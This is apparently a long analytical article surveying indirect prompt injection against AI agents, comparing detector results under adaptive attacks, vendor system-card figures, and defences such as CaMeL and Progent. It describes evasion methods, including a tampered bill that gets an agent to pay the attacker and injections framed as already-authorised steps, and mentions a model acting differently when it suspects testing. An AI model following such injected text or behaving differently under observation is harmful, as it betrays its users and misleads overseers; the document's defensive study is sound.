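| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 77.2% → 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 70.2% → 47.4% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, whichever model the agent used. With GPT-4o-mini, 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Most of the successful attacks were in the banking suite, where the success rate was 56.3%, not far below the 67.4% without a detector. The rate was 15.2% in the Slack suite and 8.6% in the travel suite.

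Injections are difficult to detect in banking tasks because bills normally contain payment instructions. Ma and colleagues describe a case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill that the attacker has altered. PIGuard removed nearly all of the fixed injection, which addressed the assistant directly. The adapted one presented the attacker's account as the bill's payment details and contained nothing that read as an order to an AI. PIGuard left it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

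Adapted attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more for the agent to find out. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, they succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request stated the action and all its details. This rose to 31.1% when the agent had to look up a detail such as the amount, and to 54.2% when the request told it to do whatever a document said. There were only 24 cases of the last kind, but the pattern was the same with Protect AI's detector.

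The adapted figures can be too low for weak detectors. With GPT-4o-mini and Prompt Guard, the fixed attack succeeded in 54.2% of cases and the adapted ones in 49.4%, because the program had to report a newly written injection even when an old one worked better. A real attacker would use the old one. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and give no margins of error, so small differences in these results mean little.

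### Why the two studies give such different figures

PIGuard's figure is 28.0%, while those for the other three detectors are 90% or above. For PIGuard, the two figures to compare are 28.0% and 71%, which the two studies obtained in different ways.

| | Nasr and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker learns | The agent's response and the detector's score and verdict | How often the injection worked |
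| Budget | Up to 800 tries per case | Six rewrites per goal |
| What one injection has to work on | A single user request | Every request that leads to the same text |
| Agent's model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini |
| Environments | Office, Slack, travel | Banking, Slack, travel |

The factor in the third row makes a large difference to the measured success rate. In an invented example, ten users each give their agent a different task, and all ten agents read the same web page. With the same detector and agents, an attacker who can write a separate injection for each task, and keep trying, might eventually succeed in nine of the ten (90%), but in only three (30%) if they have to use the same injection for all ten.

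So the higher figures measure how often a persistent, well-informed attacker succeeds, and the lower ones measure how often a low-effort attack works on whoever happens to read it. The higher figures matter more to a company worried about being singled out, while the lower ones are closer to the situation of a person whose browser comes across a page planted by an attacker.

Ma and colleagues say the attacker in the earlier study has complete knowledge of the defence. This somewhat overstates what the attacker knew about the detectors, since the evolutionary search used their scores and verdicts but not their parameters.

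### Training detectors against adaptive attacks

If rewritten attacks get past a detector, its developer can add rewritten attacks to the training data. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a small classifier this way. It checks a tool output sentence by sentence and removes the suspicious ones. To judge a sentence s in a tool output t, given the user's request q, it uses two lists of numbers:

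φ(s) and φ(q + t) − φ(q + t without s),

where φ is a model that turns text into numbers. The first list represents the sentence alone. The second represents how much the request and the tool output change when the sentence is removed, which helps show whether it belongs there.

In training, the classifier learns from original injections and from versions altered to evade detection. The quantity it tries to minimise is

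(1 − α) × error on the original texts + α × error on the altered texts.

If α is 0, this is ordinary training. A higher α gives more weight to evasion and usually reduces performance on ordinary tasks. The researchers produced the altered versions either by having a language model paraphrase the injections or by having a program change the lists of numbers directly, without checking that any real sentence would produce them. Paraphrasing worked slightly better.

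Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik report that their classifier did better than existing defences in security, usefulness or both, including when AutoDojo adapted its attacks to it. This is the most encouraging result for a detector under adaptive attack, but it needs an outside test because two of the three researchers also worked on *AutoDojo*, and the team generated the classifier's training data from examples in the same three AgentDojo suites that *AutoDojo* uses. They also tested the classifier on AgentDyn, whose tools and attack goals were new to it.

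*AutoDojo* itself gives a reason for doubt, which is that an attacker can run the same program again on the new version of a detector, however it was trained, and look for whatever still gets through. Nasr and colleagues add that in image recognition, training on attacks made in advance gave little protection, but searching for new attacks against the classifier throughout its training helped. The paraphrases don't meet that standard, since the language model wrote them without testing them on the detector. Even training that meets the standard may not be enough for text, because DataSentinel's developers did train it against a simulated attacker that kept adapting.

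*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that does 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder to evade on purpose. It proposes combining detectors that work on different principles, so that an attacker has to evade all of them with one text. The proposal is reasonable, but Nasr and colleagues say their attacks still worked against several stacked detectors. Those detectors were mostly classifiers of the same type, which may well share the same weaknesses.

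*AttriGuard* (2026) takes another approach, checking whether a tool call follows from the user's request or from text the agent has read. Here too the developers ran the test themselves, using an attack program that took the defence into account on 61 AgentDojo cases. They report that attacks succeeded much less often than against older defences, and no more often when they raised the limit from 200 to 500 tries. The altered bill would still be a problem, because when the attacker's goal coincides with the user's task, the outside text doesn't have to cause any additional action.

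A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works if the attacker was poor. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PISmith* how a language model that learns to write injections by trial and error can become a poor attacker. Nearly every attempt against a strong defence fails, so the model learns from a few lucky successes, starts repeating them and stops exploring. A tester could easily mistake the resulting low success rate for robustness. Yin and colleagues therefore rewarded variety while successes were rare and gave each success more weight. They then tested eight defences and concluded that the best ones couldn't both withstand the attacks and leave the application useful.

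### Detectors as a cost to attackers

One argument for detectors is that few real attackers resemble the ones in these tests. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets no score back and may not learn whether the injection worked. Each blocked attempt could also alert the company. On this view, a detector that a determined attacker can beat is still worth having if it makes most attacks slower, riskier or more expensive.

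Even Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited layer of defence that can block unsophisticated attacks, such as many of those found in the field scans.

Their results also show that detectors slow an attacker down. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and no detector, the search needed a median of 13 tries to find its first working injection. The median rose to 21 with Prompt Guard, 22 with Model Armor, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard, though even 46 tries is very few for a program. These medians exclude searches that never succeeded, so they understate the delay.

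Detectors made more difference in *AutoDojo*, where the attacker had less information. Adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 52.4% of the time without a detector, 28.0% with PIGuard and 15.4% with Protect AI. But both detectors also removed harmless text that the agent needed, and it completed about a third fewer ordinary tasks. Prompt Guard had little effect on ordinary tasks or on the attacks, 49.4% of which still succeeded.

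In one test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google offers it to developers, with the service's outside defences switched on. Within 25 tries per case, their attacker broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases, and a publicly available attack program broke 2. This suggests that a commercial service can withstand a modest effort. The test doesn't show how much the outside defences contributed, because the researchers didn't repeat it with them switched off.

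Other results weaken the argument based on limited tries. When Ma and colleagues allowed only two rewrites instead of six, attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard still succeeded in 26.0% of cases, and allowing twelve raised this only to 30.8%. The program started from injections that other researchers had already developed, which a criminal could also do. It also didn't need the detector's score. When the researchers supplied PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the rewritten injections got past the detector more easily but were worse at getting the agent to follow them.

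An attacker can also make most attempts elsewhere, so the company under attack might see only the last one. Anyone can download PIGuard or Prompt Guard, or open an account with a commercial assistant, and practise there first. Yin and colleagues show that practice on one kind of task can carry over to others. They trained their attacking model on 100 question-answering examples, then used it on thirteen sets of tasks that included summarising and searching long documents.

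Where the attacker practises also affects how easily a company can notice the attack from its alarms. Suppose an attacker needs 46 tries, makes all of them against one company, and the detector flags half. That produces 23 alarms about similar messages, which could stand out if the company groups its alarms by sender. If the attacker practises elsewhere, the company may get one alarm or none. In the earlier example of 100,000 tool outputs, a single real alarm would be among about a thousand false ones.

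Neither *The Attacker Moves Second* nor *AutoDojo* measures how many attempts a company would have noticed before one succeeded. Companies that run detectors could check their own logs to see whether flagged messages from the same source came before a successful attack. Many deployments would first need a different response to flagged messages, because a controller that silently drops one and carries on lets the attacker try again.

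## How well the models themselves resist, by their developers' measurements

When a detector misses an injection, the model may still ignore it. Developers train their models to do this and carry on with the user's task, and some publish how often attacks still succeed. The latest success rates for single attacks are often below 1%, but rates vary a lot with the setting, the attacker and the number of attempts. The developers ran most of these tests themselves.

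### How developers train models to resist

A developer can teach a model the order of priority among the system prompt, the user and tool outputs. The developer trains it on examples where these sources conflict, such as a web page containing instructions to do something the user didn't want, and rewards it for obeying the higher-ranking source. The model learns to give more weight to the role tags around each passage, but Ye and colleagues found that the tags still don't guarantee it will follow the order of priority.

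StruQ, a research method, makes the boundary between prompt and data harder to forge. The program around the model puts the developer's instructions and the outside text into separate sections, marks them with reserved tokens, and deletes any such tokens from the outside text so that an attacker can't imitate the boundary. The researchers then train the model on examples where the correct answer ignores instructions planted in the data section. However, the model is only trained to respect the boundary, whereas a database enforces the equivalent rule for a parameterised query.

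SecAlign, a later method, trains the model on pairs of answers. Each example has an input x containing the user's request and an injection, a good answer g that deals only with the request, and a bad answer b that follows the injection. If P is the probability the model gives to an answer, and P₀ is the same probability before this training, the training tries to increase

M = log [P(g | x) / P(b | x)] − log [P₀(g | x) / P₀(b | x)].

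M measures how much the model's preference for the good answer has grown. Ordinary fine-tuning only trains the model to give the good answer, while SecAlign also trains it to avoid the bad one. But the probability of the bad answer never reaches zero, and the training directly covers only the examples in the training set.

StruQ and SecAlign train models on injections prepared in advance. A developer can instead use reinforcement learning to train the model against an automated attacker that keeps producing new ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, which learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used this approach to make Astra resist malicious instructions while still finishing legitimate tasks.

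*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google had, by 2025, continuously run adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini. SecurityWeek reports that Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 to resist the attacks it discovered.

None of these methods guarantees resistance, because a stronger attacker may find wording that the training missed. Nasr and colleagues got past both StruQ and a later version of SecAlign. Developers also cannot train a model to ignore every instruction in the data it reads, because users want it to follow some of them.

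### Anthropic's tests of Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic published detailed prompt injection results in its Claude Opus 5 system card, the report on testing and safety released with the model. The tests covered coding, web browsing, and computer use, in which the agent works through the screen as a person would.

Shade, an attack program made by the security company Gray Swan, supplied the attacks for the coding and computer use tests, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic optimised Shade against the test cases themselves for computer use. For coding, it optimised Shade on earlier models and then used it against the new ones, so the coding test partly measures whether old attacks still work. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, supplied the browser attacks, with ten attempts per scenario.

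The added safeguards in the coding and computer use tests were probes, which check tool outputs for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The added safeguard in the browser test was auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table gives results for models that reason step by step before acting.

| Setting | Model | Successful attempts, without safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without → with |
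|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios) | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 → 15 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 → 11 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 → 5 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 → 4 |
| Computer use (14 scenarios) | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 → 8 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 → 3 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 → 4 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 → 1 |
| Browser (129 scenarios) | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 → 1 |
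| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 → 0 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 → 0 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 → 0 |

Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8 in all three settings. A model's result in one setting doesn't reliably predict its result in another. Mythos 5 resisted almost every attempt in coding, but nearly a third succeeded in the browser. Step-by-step reasoning didn't have a consistent effect either. Switching it off raised the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser.

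In the browser, most of the weaker models' protection came from the safeguards. Auto mode reduced Mythos 5's attack success rate from 29.7% to zero without any change to the model. The probes helped much less in computer use. Shade succeeded in one more scenario against Opus 4.8 with them than without them, presumably by chance.

The zeros in the browser test are consistent with a low but nonzero success rate. If similar attacks could break 2.3% of scenarios, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but describes environments that already contain the attacks, so it is unclear how much the red-teamers revised their attacks to get past auto mode.

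Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

### OpenAI's and Google's own tests

OpenAI tested Astra with attacks from GPT-Red. Indirect injections failed in 99.79% of cases, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. The attack success rate therefore fell to about an eighteenth, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The 99.79% figure is an average over the whole test, with no separate results for browsing, coding and computer use.

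OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so part of this gain may be specific to that attacker. In its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI guarded against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It doesn't describe the same precaution for injections.

Another test in the Astra card suggests that a model's resistance to an injection depends heavily on how it is presented. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with a simulated message board, where messages encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI classifies the results under communication between agents, but the messages are effectively indirect injections because they are instructions from an untrusted source. Sol followed them 52% of the time, although it had resisted over 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Astra read and engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never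 followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the 52% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

Google's figures are harder to compare with these. VentureBeat found no absolute attack success rates in Gemini 3's model card. Some of the most informative results for newer Gemini models come from Kurakin and colleagues, whose attacking agents eventually succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in most scenarios. The injected action was harmless, which may have made the model less likely to resist. Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker in that test, so the result doesn't show how its own resistance compares with that of Opus 5 or Astra.

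Outside evidence on another model in the Gemini 4 family, Gemini 4 Carbon, is limited. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on Carbon. PromptArmor claims that no other known benchmark includes any, which could mean that Carbon is very resistant or that few people have tested it.

### A benchmark that Anthropic and OpenAI share

Both companies also report results on a Gray Swan benchmark that builds on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?*. For the benchmark, participants attacked frontier models in 28 new scenarios, trying to make agents leak data, destroy it, compromise a system or spend money. Anthropic used a version with 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. OpenAI used a version with 1,810, including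 some from a later round in April 2026.

People revised these attacks during the competition, but the attacks are not rewritten for the model under test. "Fifteen attempts" means fifteen tries with attacks from the collection, and the table shows the estimated chance that at least one succeeds.

| Model | Anthropic's results (1,130 attacks) | OpenAI's results (1,810 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
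| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

Opus 5's score can't be compared directly with Astra's, which is four times as high, because the two companies used different versions of the test and different safeguards. Sol scored 20.0% on Anthropic's version and 27.0% on OpenAI's, so Astra would probably have scored below 8.5% on Anthropic's version. OpenAI reports Astra's score with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Claude without safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, with whatever protection those included.

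Results for Terra and Luna, smaller versions of GPT-5.6, raise doubts about internal tests. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's own indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which makes Luna the most resistant by a small margin. The order is reversed on Gray Swan's attacks, where Luna's rate is more than double Sol's. Astra's improvement over Sol is also smaller there, at about threefold compared with eighteenfold on OpenAI's attacks. Counting success within fifteen attempts instead of one explains part of that difference, but probably not most of it.

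Results for Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 also depend on the test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the model resisted adaptive attackers about as well as the company's frontier models in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mainly in tasks that use a graphical screen.

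### One attempt and many attempts

The success rate for a single attempt measures how often one injection works, while the rate within many attempts measures how often a persistent attacker eventually gets in. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

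If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured figures are lower because scenarios differ in difficulty. If pᵢ is the chance of success per attempt in scenario i, and there are m scenarios, then

success within k attempts = (1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k].

Attacks succeed early in scenarios where each attempt is likely to work, and further attempts achieve little where the chance is close to zero, so nobody can calculate the success rate for repeated attempts from the rate for a single attempt.

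Without safeguards, Shade's single-attempt success rates against Opus 5 were almost identical in coding (0.56%) and computer use (0.54%). In computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, so Shade broke 7% of the scenarios. In coding, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios (33%). A persistent attacker who picks a scenario at random would therefore have a much better chance in coding, even though the single-attempt rates were almost the same.

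The single-attempt rate still matters, especially for an injection that many agents read. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, if 100,000 agents each encountered one attack, about 200 would follow it. The rate is an average over many different attacks, and a criminal would choose one of the more effective ones.

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, because real attackers don't know the details of their target's system and risk detection each time they try. The argument is fair for an attacker who repeatedly emails one company, but it is less reassuring when the target is a standard product, because the attacker can practise on it first.

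### Successive models on the same test

The longest comparison within one developer's models is for computer use. VentureBeat reports that in a test of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt. Within 200 attempts, they succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in the July card, so Anthropic probably used the same set.

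On that assumption, the number of scenarios broken without safeguards fell from 11 for Opus 4.6 to 7 for Opus 4.8, released in May, and 1 for Opus 5, released in July. With safeguards, the number was 8 for both earlier models and 1 for Opus 5. Most of the improvement came with Opus 5, and more from the model than from the safeguards. The test has only 14 scenarios, and over several releases a developer's training may become tailored to its own test, even if the scenarios stay out of the training data. But if Shade also improved over those months, as it may have, the figures understate the progress.

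Such a comparison can mislead when the test changes, as the coding results show. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In the July card, Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. It is more likely that the attacks or scenarios had become harder than that the newer model was worse. The February result alone could have suggested that injection was no longer a problem for coding agents.

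Browser results also come from different tests. In late 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and found success rates of 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards at the time reduced Opus 4.5's rate only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Opus 4.8 later scored 31.5% in the 129-scenario test, so the two sets of figures can't be read as a trend. Comparisons between models and between safeguards are sound within each test, and the better safeguards made a large difference in both.

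### Who checked the results

Outsiders contributed to most of these tests, but rarely ran them.

| Result | Source of the attacks | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding and computer use | Gray Swan's attack program | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, browser | Professional red-teamers | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Competition participants | Anthropic |
| Astra, GPT-Red attacks | OpenAI | OpenAI |
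| Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | Competition participants | Gray Swan, with OpenAI |

Gray Swan built its benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers. The benchmark is more independent than a company's internal test, but the companies whose models it ranks helped create it, and Dziemian and colleagues include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

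Anthropic's earlier cards also included a live bug bounty, in which outsiders earned money for successful attacks on the latest model. The bounty for Opus 5 wasn't ready when its card came out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says that the UK government's institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, but it doesn't mention prompt injection.

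According to the same article, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model resists injections better when it suspects a test, its results could overstate its resistance in real use.

Independent attackers have sometimes achieved much higher success rates. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode found no successes in 720 runs, but that the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts. These results are compatible because the commissioned test measured resistance to a chosen set of attacks, while Rehberger is a skilled attacker who used an attack of his own.

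The adaptive test in *BrowseSafe++* is the closest outside check on Anthropic's browser results. Its revised injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 7.90% of tasks with state-changing goals. In Anthropic's test, attacks succeeded in 9 of 129 scenarios (7%) when allowed ten attempts at each. The two tests used different pages, attacks and numbers of attempts, so the similar rates may be a coincidence. *BrowseSafe++* still supports Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 5 is hard to push into harmful actions.

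### Whether developers think the problem can be solved

Developers have become more confident in their models but do not claim that prompt injection will go away. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the zero result in Anthropic's browser test with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

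Google writes that indirect injection "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google DeepMind had earlier said, similarly, that robustness would require defences at every layer of an AI system, including the model and the application around it (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

These statements are consistent with the reported gains, because a success rate of 0.21% applies to a particular collection of attacks, while a solution would also have to stop attacks that nobody has written yet. Developers can also benefit commercially from both the warnings and the good results. Calling the problem unsolvable lowers expectations before the next incident, and reporting that no attacks succeeded attracts customers. But there is good reason to believe the warnings, since they agree with the structural argument and with the results of outside attackers.

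Developers have also begun to run out of useful fixed tests. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models scored at or near the maximum, and OpenAI dropped two of its injection tests for the same reason. Anthropic's products still don't rely on the model alone. Claude Cowork, the product in its browser test, always runs the injection probes, even when the user has turned auto mode off.

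## Defences that do not depend on recognising an injection

According to ReversingLabs, the leaders of OWASP's 2026 list advise developers to build the system around a model so that nothing critical breaks when an attacker fools the model, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate. In OWASP's announcement of the list, Steve Wilson similarly calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

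Researchers call these controls system-level defences, and most are ordinary programs outside the model. In the inbox attack, such a defence would only have to keep the salary file inside the company, not detect the white text under the stranger's signature.

### Two rules for combining tools

Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching the data and sending it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to give instructions, or no way to receive the data.

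The outside channel is easy to overlook. Willison notes that any tool that makes a web request can carry stolen data, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. EchoLeak used an image to do this. If a developer removes a mail assistant's ability to send mail but lets it display outside images, the assistant still has all three parts of the trifecta.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a similar rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

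- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, with a person approving its actions or some other reliable check.

Meta's B and C are broader than the matching properties in Willison's trifecta, though Help Net Security describes Meta's rule as a budget on his three. Suppose an agent can read web pages and delete files on a company server but can't send anything out. It therefore lacks Willison's trifecta, but it still has all three of Meta's properties, since an injected instruction could make it delete the files.

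The office worker's inbox assistant breaks both rules, because it reads strangers' mail, opens company files and sends messages. Meta discusses a very similar assistant and suggests three fixes. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't summarise a new customer's query, and a trusted colleague might still forward a stranger's email. It could work without sensitive data, which suits a test system but not a real mailbox. The most practical option is to let it send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The assistant then couldn't send the salary file to an unknown address without someone's approval.

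Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Willison (*New prompt injection papers*, 2025) objects that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. An agent can do harm with just those two, for instance by posting an attacker's message on a public forum. Meta claims only that its rule avoids the most serious consequences of injection, and it lists spam among the problems the rule doesn't solve. Someone who reads the diagram without that qualification could still think the combination is safe.

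### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans the task and another reads the untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the design. Applied to the worker's request for a summary of her unread mail, it would work like this:

1. A privileged model receives the worker's request, but none of the mail. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python.
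2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It stores the twelve messages without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to a quarantined model, which can read them but has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy receives the name of the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

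The plan might contain only three lines:

```
messages = read_unread_mail()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", messages)
show_to_user(summary)
```

Only the quarantined model reads the stranger's hidden instructions. It may well follow them, but it can only return a different summary. The plan has no step that opens the salary file, and nothing in the email can add one.

Separating the models isn't enough when the plan needs a detail from untrusted text. Suppose the worker asks the agent to send the salary file to the accountant, whose address is in a recent email. The plan now rightly includes sending the file, but an injection could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the accountant's.

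The labels are there to stop this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes policies that refuse to send a confidential document to an unauthorised recipient, even if the quarantined model took the address from an injected text. In symbols, the policy allows the agent to send document d to recipient r only if

r ∈ Readers(d),

where Readers(d) is the set of people who may see the document. The labels must also follow the data when a plan combines two values. Only people who may read both x and y should be able to read the result:

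Readers(x combined with y) = Readers(x) ∩ Readers(y).

Without this rule, an agent could release a confidential figure by copying it into a public note.

CaMeL's protection depends on correct labels and policies, not on how an attacker words the injection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises using Python for the plans, because even a restricted version keeps features, such as error handling, that make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

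According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the developers' results, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. A company also has to rewrite its agent to use CaMeL.

### Progent: rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that a developer can place between an existing agent and its tools. The system checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that doesn't match a rule. One rule might allow Slack messages only to the user's own account.

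If a user asks for a summary of unread mail, the rules could allow the agent only to read mail. But a user doesn't always say at the start which tools a task will need. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user tells the agent to do whatever Alice's email says. Progent's policy model, a language model that writes the rules, first allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the policy model proposes rules that allow this too. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy model limits the messages to that name.

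One of the recent messages contains an injection that asks for a copy of the inbox. It reaches the policy model in the same way that Alice's instructions did, and the policy model might propose a rule allowing it. Progent therefore checks whether each proposed update would allow anything new. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent automatically accepts a new policy P′ only when

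A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. Any update that would allow a new call needs approval. The developer can have a person decide, or set Progent to deny or approve all such requests automatically.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless tools and seemed relevant to the task.

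Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion in these tests, to imitate a careless user. This makes the result more impressive but also means the solver's check couldn't have stopped a fooled policy model from granting a permission. The 1.0% rate therefore depends partly on how well GPT-4o resisted AgentDojo's fixed attacks when it wrote the rules. With other policy models, the rate stayed below 5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

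### An adaptive test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues compared the designs of seven system-level defences, including CaMeL and Progent. They warned that confidence in these defences rested mainly on tests with fixed attacks, as confidence in detectors had before adaptive attackers broke them. Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, had tried some adaptive attacks on it and reported success rates of roughly 0.5–4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated that kind of test on a weaker model, but Progent was the only defence they attacked.

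Both the agent and the policy model were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers took the first eight user tasks in each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and office environments and paired each task with every attacker goal in the same environment. They left out the travel environment because the model kept getting stuck in long loops. They ran the whole test three times.

The fixed attack was AgentDojo's message disguised as an important note from the user. The adaptive attack was a handwritten template that presented the harmful action as a routine step someone had already authorised, so that the policy model would allow it. The table gives averages over the three runs, and the task figures come from runs with the fixed attack.

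| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent, fixed attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | User tasks completed, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

Progent withstood both attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks in two of the three environments. It also needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found little loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, so the small model may have been bad at writing rules.

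The results from the office environment are not evidence for or against Progent, because the attacks there failed without it. In one case, the agent read a calendar entry containing an injection, ignored the injection and answered the user's question about her appointments. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the small model tends to stick to a task that only requires reading, whereas banking and Slack tasks already involve sending money or messages.

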